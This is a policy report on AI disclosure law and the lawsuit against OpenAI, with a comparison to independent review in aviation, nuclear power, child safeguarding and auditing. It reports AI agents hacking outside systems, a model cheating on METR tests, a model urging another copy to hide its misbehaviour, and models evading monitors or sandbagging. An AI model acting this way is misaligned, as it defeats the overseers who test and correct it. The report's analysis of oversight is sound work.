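California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the attacks (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

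OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an OpenAI agent that allegedly broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

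Both accounts could be partly true. A company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents an investigator needs to check what it said. No court has ruled on the claims.

#### What the case could reveal

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, as well as repayment of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. The orders therefore matter more than the penalties, unless the court counts violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements.

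The lawsuit may also produce more information than SB 53 has. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The public would see some of this if it became evidence in open court, but a settlement before trial could keep most of it private.

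### How much developers disclose

The best-known measure of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the 2024 scores that Bommasani and colleagues cite. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which ranged from training data and computing power to the monitoring of models in use. Companies received a point for each item they disclosed well enough. Some companies supplied information for the assessment, and in other cases the researchers searched for it themselves.

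The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among the large frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release.

The 18-point drop overstates the decline. Several companies that did badly were new to the index, and some that had done well in 2024 were no longer in it. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49, and seven scored lower. The researchers had also changed the indicators, so even these scores aren't fully comparable. But some falls, such as Meta's from 60 to 31, are probably too large for the new indicators to explain entirely. The index appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for the law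 but can't show whether the law has worked.

Safety frameworks also score poorly in close reviews. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or what capabilities would make it pause development. The scores measure only the documents, and a company with a vague framework may still have careful staff. But under SB 53 the state holds a company to its framework, so gaps in the framework limit what the state can enforce.

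In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied. The group had found a real discrepancy between the text and the company's reading of it, but that doesn't prove a violation. The dispute also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, since a vague framework is harder to break.

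A proper study of compliance would need to compare each framework with what the company did, but outsiders can check only whether the required documents exist and include the mandatory summaries.

### Who is the disclosure for?

Critics of AI disclosure complain that lawmakers and researchers list what companies should reveal without first deciding who will use the information. EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, criticised the first Transparency Index in 2023 partly because many of its indicators suited commercial products. An open research model could lose points for lacking policies it barely needed, even if researchers could download and study it.

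The criticism fits parts of SB 53. A business choosing a model can use the list of intended uses and restrictions, but the list of supported languages won't help anyone judge a catastrophic risk. The summaries of risk assessments are more relevant, but readers need different information from them. An insurer wants to know how often failures happen and how much they cost, a researcher wants the method, and a regulator wants to know how close the model came to a dangerous threshold. The legislature declared in the law that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary but set no standard format or measure for the risk summaries, so two companies can comply fully and still publish results that can't be compared.

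SB 53 requires developers to send summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, but it doesn't expressly empower the office to demand the tests behind them. *Trust but Verify* offers a better defence of the law, describing it as a way to produce evidence for future policy, which would make legislators the main users. The paper also accepts that California must still ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

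Those legislators will get annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027. The first will cover only events that met the definition, so it would leave out the July attack. It would also leave out most of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI told the attorney general about, unless they turn out to be much more serious than the one at Hugging Face.

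## Which AI safety indicators could be defined well enough to mandate?

Two papers from 2026 propose safety information that frontier developers could report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people can still oversee it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. The table gives a workable definition for each of six figures that a law might require.

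| Indicator | Unit | Denominator | Who would measure it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Confirmed actions per million runs | Monitored runs | The developer, from its monitoring records | Give agents such broad permissions that little counts as unauthorised |
| Monitoring of internal use | Percentage of agent actions | All agent actions on every internal system | The developer; an auditor could compare monitoring records with computing records | Leave out some systems, or use a monitor that catches little |
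| Time from detecting an incident to reporting it | Hours | None for a single incident; all reported incidents for an average | The developer and the authority, from time stamps | Postpone the official moment of detection |
| AI research done by AI | Percentage of research work | All research tasks, weighted by how long a person would need | The developer, with outside raters | Split AI-led work into many small tasks |
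| Length of task a model can complete | Hours a skilled person would need, at a 50% success rate | Attempts at a fixed set of tasks | An outside tester | Train the model on similar tasks |
| Time between internal and public release | Days | None; one figure per model | The developer, from access records | Rename the model to restart the clock |

### Unauthorised actions

Suppose developers A and B each run their agents 20 million times in a year. A's agents take 12 unauthorised actions per million runs and B's take 6. A monitors a quarter of its runs and B monitors all of them. If the monitors catch every unauthorised action in the runs they cover, A finds 60 and B finds 120. Dividing these counts by all 20 million runs gives 3 per million for A and 6 for B, so A's measured rate is half of B's even though its actual rate is twice as high.

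A law could fix this by making companies divide by only the runs they monitor. A would then have to report 60 actions in 5 million runs, which is 12 per million. It should still report its coverage, because the runs it monitors may not be typical. If A monitors only its riskiest work, 12 is too high for the company as a whole, and if it monitors only routine coding, 12 is probably too low.

Real monitors also miss some unauthorised actions. If B's monitor caught only half, B would report 3 per million instead of 6. Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor finds, much as METR's researcher did when trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. Without that estimate, a company that improves its monitor will seem to have less obedient agents.

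The rate of blocked actions can differ a hundredfold depending on whether it is counted per decision or per run. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21 per million decisions. If runs averaged 100 decisions and none had more than one blocked, the rate would be about 2,100 per million runs. Neither number is a rate of unauthorised actions, since a monitor can block harmless actions and let harmful ones through.

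Companies also need a shared definition of "unauthorised". They could compare each action with a written list of what the agent may do. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track such permission lists, which they consider one of the easier measures. A company could lower its rate of unauthorised actions by lengthening the list, so it would also have to report changes to the list. Chan and colleagues also propose counting incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. They want governments to collect these counts confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would make companies more willing to report, but would hide the difference between A and B.

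### What counts as monitoring?

Anthropic says its monitor checks every action on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

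Anthropic's monitoring coverage is therefore 100% if a software check counts, but at most about one transcript in a million if a person has to read the alert. The low figure is understandable, since nobody could read every transcript. But a law should require separate figures for software checks before an action, software checks afterwards and human review. It should also cover every system where agents work, since 100% coverage on the most-used platform doesn't show how well the others are monitored.

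Charnock and colleagues propose measuring the share of changes to a developer's training pipeline that a human expert reviews, a narrower figure that may be more useful. The pipeline is the software and data that produce the next model, so an error or sabotage there could affect every later version. A company could raise its score by bundling many changes into one or approving them unread. Chan and colleagues suggest rechecking old work to count the errors that reviewers missed. This would expose careless approval, though they expect it to take more effort than the other oversight measures.

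### When does the clock start?

Suppose a monitor flags an agent's action on a Monday. An employee reads the alert on Thursday, the company's lawyers decide the following Wednesday that it was a reportable incident, and the company reports it two days later. The reporting delay is eleven days if counted from the flag, eight from the employee's reading and two from the lawyers' decision. Existing laws already count reporting deadlines from different points.

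A legal deadline can't start at the flag if a company's software produces 100,000 flags a week. Starting it at the first human reading is more practical, but a company could then gain time by leaving flags unread. It should therefore report the time from flag to reading and the time from reading to report separately. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's own proposed measures of oversight include review time. These times mean little without the coverage figures, because a company whose monitors detect nothing will have no late reports.

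The gap between internal and public release is similarly hard to define, because staff may try early versions of a model for weeks before anyone relies on it. Charnock and colleagues focus on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core systems. A law could define the gap as the number of days from a model's first use for one of these tasks to its release to the general public. For models it has not released, the company would have to report the number of days so far. Otherwise, the figures would leave out the models that outsiders know least about.

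A company may have a good reason for a long gap, such as safety testing, but the gap still makes its public models a poor guide to its real position. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on Anthropic's progress, Zvi notes that including recent internal models raised an estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

### How much AI research does AI do?

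In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much they used AI. A separate Claude model rated the results on the research group Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy).

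At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so AI's share depends heavily on which level is the cut-off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave another figure, putting Claude's share of the company's new code at over 80% in May.

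A model rating its own work could easily overstate or understate what it did. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures. A basic check need not be expensive. Independent experts could rate a random sample of 400 tasks and estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share that Claude leads.

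It is harder to agree on how much each task should count. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, AI leads 26 that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work by time. Companies might also want to skew the figure, upward to impress investors or downward to help them avoid regulation.

Staff surveys are a cheaper alternative, but not a very good one. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how employees used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

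None of these figures shows how much faster research is going, which is probably what a regulator most wants to know. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR used interviews with employees and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. A company couldn't produce a similar estimate every quarter by filling in a form.

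Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, explains that when work helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work. Counting it as safety work would have produced a higher figure. The data came from one week in July, so a mandate would need to cover the whole reporting period or have someone other than the developer choose the week.

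### Three answers for one model

METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

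In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
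|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust.

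If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under the standard scoring rule and above it under the other two. Regulators would have to fix the rule in advance. They would also have to fix the instructions given to the model, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

### Why test scores go out of date

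A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. If one model scores 97% and its successor 99%, the test can't show whether the second is slightly better or far more capable. In 2024, models scored about 20% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research results. Fifteen months later, they had saturated it. Stanford HAI (2026) found that tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

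METR's tasks have the same problem. Only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can show that its time horizon is long but can't put an upper limit on it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

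Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on two existing tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least every 90 days. They admit that both may be close to saturation. A law that names particular tests could be out of date before it takes effect, so an agency should be able to replace them. Developers would then need to run the old and new tests on the same models to make results from before and after the change comparable.

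A model that scores well on long test tasks may also be unable to do equally long tasks at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing much shorter tasks than test results suggest. Real projects often lack the clear goals and software-checkable answers that test tasks have. His evidence comes from figures that the companies chose to release, but it is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what AI can do at work.

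### When a model can tell it is in a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will underestimate how often the model misbehaves in normal use. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. Repeating the test wouldn't fix either problem, because the model could behave the same way each time.

This makes a falling rate of misbehaviour difficult to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught them and the company had shared them. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported, the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

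A mandate could make this worse by putting companies under pressure to report fewer unauthorised actions. A company might train its model against whatever the monitor flags, and the model could learn to evade the monitor. Developers should count unauthorised actions in real use as well as in tests, and disclose whether they used the monitor's output in training. Regulators should avoid fining a company just because it reports a high count.

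Limited time and access restrict what outside testers can learn about a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside groups had less than a week with one Anthropic model before its release. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

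### What could a law require now?

Monitoring coverage is ready to mandate, as long as developers list their internal systems and count software checks separately from human review. The time between a flag and its review by a person, and the time between that review and a report, are also ready. Developers could send these figures to the regulator every 90 days. They could report the dates of internal releases at the same time, but confidentially at first, since the dates could reveal a new model to rivals months before its launch.

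The rate of unauthorised actions needs a common method of measurement before disclosure is mandated. Developers could start by classifying the same few hundred transcripts and comparing their answers. If one company finds 10 unauthorised actions in them and another finds 40, their published rates would not be comparable. The share of research done by AI needs a similar trial, with an agreed task list and human raters. Until then, companies could report their raw counts and definitions to the regulator.

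Task length works better as part of a written report that gives the result under each scoring rule and explains how the model cheated. Written reports also suit three of the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues consider most important: which worrying behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, and what safeguards it uses. A single score for any of these would leave out too much. A law can still specify the questions, so that companies can't skip the awkward ones.

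Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since the record can expose a company only if someone can compare it with what happened inside. A regulator could start by recalculating the figures from the original logs for a few randomly chosen days each quarter.

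## How do jointly run reviews stay independent in other fields?

Anyone who checks a company's figures needs its records, and often its staff to explain them. Reviewers in other fields also depend on the companies they review. In aviation, for example, the people who know most about a failed part usually work for its manufacturer, which may have to pay damages if the part caused a crash.

The table compares four long-established kinds of review: air accident investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), inspections of American nuclear plants by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), reviews of serious child abuse cases in England, and audits of American companies' accounts.

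| | Air accidents | Nuclear plants | Child abuse cases | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The president appoints the board, with the Senate's consent; the board employs the investigators | INPO, whose own board consists of utility chief executives | The local council, police and health service | A committee of the company's independent directors |
| Who pays | Congress | The utilities | The same three bodies | The company |
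| What reviewers may see | Anything relevant, by subpoena if necessary | Plant data, staff and operations, by agreement | Agencies' records, by court order if necessary | The accounts and the evidence behind them |
| Who writes the conclusions | NTSB staff; the board votes on them | INPO | The reviewer, whom the three bodies supervise | The auditor |
| What the public sees | The factual reports, the companies' arguments and the final report | Almost nothing | Normally the full report | A short opinion, published with the accounts |

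### Air accidents

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, mostly in aviation. It copes partly by making other organisations *parties* to an investigation, as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. After a plane crash, these might be the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, is always a party. The NTSB chooses the others, and no company has a right to join.

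The federal rules, reproduced on FindLaw, limit parties to organisations that had a connection with the accident and can supply technical experts. Lawyers and people who work for insurers or claimants can't represent a party. Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids their organisation to withhold relevant information. If the organisation reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings.

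The experts then join groups that study particular subjects, such as the engines or the maintenance records. An NTSB investigator leads each group. Members sign the group's notes, and anyone who disagrees with a detail writes the objection into them. The investigator turns the notes into a factual report, which the experts check for errors but can't veto. The NTSB puts these reports in a public file.

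The companies take no part in the analysis. They can send the NTSB their own explanation of the accident, which goes into the public file, but NTSB staff write the draft conclusions. The five board members debate the draft at a public meeting and vote on it, and the companies can't speak to them there. In return for their help, the companies learn quickly about faults they may need to fix.

#### RAND's criticism

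The NTSB's chairman commissioned a study from RAND, a research organisation, out of concern about conflicts of interest. According to Salon (1999), the main defence of the system is that the parties' rival interests balance out. An airline may want to blame the aircraft, while the aircraft's manufacturer may want to blame the pilots, so each has a reason to correct the other. This protection is weaker when all the parties want to avoid the same finding.

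In *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the system works well in most circumstances, but that conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or appear to do so. The risk had grown because companies stood to lose more money and reputation after a crash. Reviewing the study for an air disaster group in *The Book Shelf*, Kahl (2001) pointed out that investigators have to know which questions to ask and be able to judge the answers. Otherwise, a ban on withholding information is of limited use.

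RAND recommended making academics, consultants and government laboratories full members of investigations. It also suggested that outsiders, such as victims' families, should be able to ask the NTSB to reconsider if new evidence emerges in a lawsuit. According to *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006), the NTSB was by then consulting outside experts regularly, but they still had a smaller role than the companies.

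Elias also describes the lobbying over American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus that crashed in New York in 2001. A former NTSB chairman said the airline and the manufacturer had both put intense pressure on board members. She thought this had delayed the investigation without changing its outcome. But the board did reorder the causes its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. Two members dissented.

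The new order had an innocent explanation, since it matched the recommendations in the final report. No outsider can be sure that lobbying played no part, but the public could at least see that the board had departed from its staff's advice and read why two members objected.

#### The sanction against Boeing

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing became a party to the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to a letter from the NTSB (2024) to the company, a senior Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation in June and speculated about the cause, without the NTSB's knowledge. Both actions broke the party agreement.

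The NTSB responded two days later. Its *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) says that Boeing would remain a party but lose access to the information investigators produced. Boeing would have to attend a public hearing but couldn't question other participants. The NTSB also offered details of the incident to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) reported that the company could lose its party status if it committed a further breach.

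The NTSB could sanction Boeing because it didn't depend on the company's goodwill. It could still subpoena Boeing's records, so Boeing lost more from the sanction than the investigators did. A reviewer who has access only by agreement is in a much weaker position, since punishing the company could end the review. Even the NTSB's subpoena power had limits, though, since Boeing told investigators that it could find no paperwork for the factory work in which its staff had removed and refitted the door plug.

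### Nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. They feared another accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. INPO's members pay for it and their chief executives sit on its board, so it isn't independent of the industry. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that the industry gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change.

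INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 or so on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). According to a 2011 account, inspection teams had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loans from utilities, and the rest joined for that one inspection and couldn't come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on its conclusions. When inspectors find a serious weakness, they record its causes and work with the plant to correct it.

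INPO rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 4. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that INPO sends its assessment to the company and reveals the grades at a conference of chief executives. There, the head of a badly run plant faces rivals who know that an accident at that plant could hurt them too. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

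Poor performance can also be expensive, because insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The law doesn't require utilities to join INPO, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it.

#### Has it worked?

Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The NEI, the industry's lobby group, says that risk at a sample of typical plants fell by a factor of three to seven over about twenty years, based on the regulator's data. But as with the NRC's performance indicators, every plant took part, and the NRC was supervising the same plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

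In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a case in which private pressure was too slow. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president wrote to the owner's directors only after the shutdown, blaming senior management. The company's leaders soon left, and the letter seems to have mattered.

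Both organisations can also miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC and INPO had both been inspecting the plant for years.

#### The public sees nothing

People who live near a reactor can read the NRC's inspection reports but not INPO's rating of it. A campaign group used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. A federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) that the NRC could keep the reports confidential.

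INPO's defenders argue that plant staff speak more frankly when their words stay private. This is plausible and may explain why INPO can be stricter than the government. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But the public can't check how well the inspections work, and Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce public inspections. In 1990 two members of Congress were already worried that the NRC might have an inappropriate relationship with INPO, and they requested the review by GAO (1991), the congressional watchdog.

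INPO does use outsiders when its decisions have legal force. It runs the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, which federal rules require. Five people decide each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

The arrangement also depends on companies believing that one company's failure would hurt them all. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. A start-up that hasn't built a reactor gets less from INPO's advice and may see it as more red tape.

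### Child abuse cases in England

When a child in England dies or suffers serious harm and the local council suspects abuse or neglect, the council must notify a national panel of experts within five working days. The council, the police and the local health service then jointly gather the basic facts in about three weeks and decide whether they could learn enough from the case to justify a full *local child safeguarding practice review*.

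If so, they hire a reviewer and must consider whether that person has a conflict of interest. The reviewer reads the agencies' records and usually talks to staff and family members. The three bodies can demand information from other organisations, such as schools, and go to court if an organisation refuses. The aim is to improve services. Other proceedings decide whether anyone committed a crime or should lose their job.

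The review should normally take no more than six months. The three bodies must publish the report unless they consider publication inappropriate, for instance because it would harm a surviving child. Even then they must publish the recommended improvements. They also send the report to the national panel, which can run its own review of a case that raises national issues.

The weakness is that the bodies under review choose, pay and supervise the reviewer. The conflict was even clearer in an earlier version of the system. After 17-month-old Peter Connelly died in the London borough of Haringey in 2007, the council's own director of children's services chaired the board responsible for the review. Inspectors judged that review inadequate, and the government ordered a second under an independent chair. The second review concluded that his death could and should have been prevented.

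#### The same findings again

Researchers have analysed these reviews in batches for decades. *Complexity and Challenge* (Brandon and colleagues, 2020), which covered 368 cases from 2014 to 2017, found many familiar problems, including agencies that failed to share what they knew about a child. The national panel found poor information sharing again in its review of the 2020 murders of two children, Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson.

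The recommendations were part of the problem with serious case reviews. *A Study of Recommendations Arising from Serious Case Reviews* (Brandon and colleagues, 2011) found that each review made nearly fifty recommendations on average. Many called for new procedures or more training, which agencies could easily record as complete. Fewer dealt with harder problems, such as how a social worker with too many cases should decide which family to visit. In 2016, a government-commissioned review by Alan Wood recommended replacing serious case reviews, and the present system followed.

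Reviews could repeat the same findings even if agencies had followed the recommendations. Reviewers study only cases that ended badly, not those in which better information sharing saved a child, and with hindsight they nearly always find a warning that someone failed to pass on. But it is hard to tell whether agencies made the changes they promised, because the three local bodies report on their own progress.

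### Company audit

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must have an outside accounting firm check its accounts. The auditor examines a sample of transactions, tests the company's financial controls and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. If it can't get the evidence it needs, it can refuse to give a clean opinion, which would alarm investors.

A company pays its own auditor, and the Enron case shows how much influence that can give the company. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Arthur Andersen, which both audited and advised Enron, objected to some of Enron's accounting methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. By the time Enron went bankrupt that December, Andersen's staff had destroyed many documents about it. Andersen collapsed the following year.

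Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their audits, but a committee of directors who don't work for the company now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The auditor can't sell the same client certain other services, such as designing accounting systems. The partner in charge of an audit must step down from that role after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief, the audit firm can't audit that company for a year.

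The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, only two of whom may be or have been certified public accountants. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, so an audit firm can't cut the board's budget in response to a bad report. The board inspects the largest firms every year and publishes the results, but doesn't name the companies whose audits it criticises.

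More than twenty years after the reforms, its inspectors still find many faulty audits. In 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The rate at the four largest American firms was 20%. These figures overstate the rate across all audits, because inspectors concentrate on the riskier ones. A weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, but investors who relied on it had less assurance than they thought.

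### Safeguards that recur

#### Appointment and funding

The best evidence for separating reviewers from the companies they review comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

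Reviewers who are independent of companies can still be vulnerable to the politicians who appoint them. By law, no more than three of the NTSB's five members may come from one party. Members also serve fixed terms, but these offer little protection if a president can end them at any time. Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026) reported that the White House fired one member, Todd Inman, in March 2026 without at first giving a reason. According to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*, the White House later accused him of misconduct, which he denies. The White House had removed the board's vice chair the year before.

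#### A right to records

The NTSB and the English safeguarding bodies can use the law to get information, while INPO relies on its members' commitment. INPO's approach has worked with established utilities because they would lose a lot by leaving. It would be riskier with a company that had little to lose by refusing. Either way, reviewers need enough expertise of their own to notice what is missing, which was one of the main concerns about the NTSB's reliance on parties.

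#### Control of the final text

Companies should be able to correct factual errors before publication. The NTSB allows this without letting them edit its conclusions, and it publishes their competing explanations, so readers can compare a manufacturer's explanation with the board's. In England, the agencies supervise the reviewer and decide what to publish, so it is harder to tell whether they softened a criticism.

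#### Cooling-off periods

Reviewers may go easy on a company they hope to work for, and may take confidential knowledge with them when they move. From 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the audit oversight board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board would inspect. Its staff could then improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's one-year hiring ban didn't apply because it covers moves from an auditor to a client, not from the board to an auditor.

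#### A duty to answer recommendations

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but a law published on govinfo requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) allows only 30 days for urgent ones. By 2006 the NTSB had made more than 12,000 recommendations to all recipients, and about 83% had led to changes it found acceptable.

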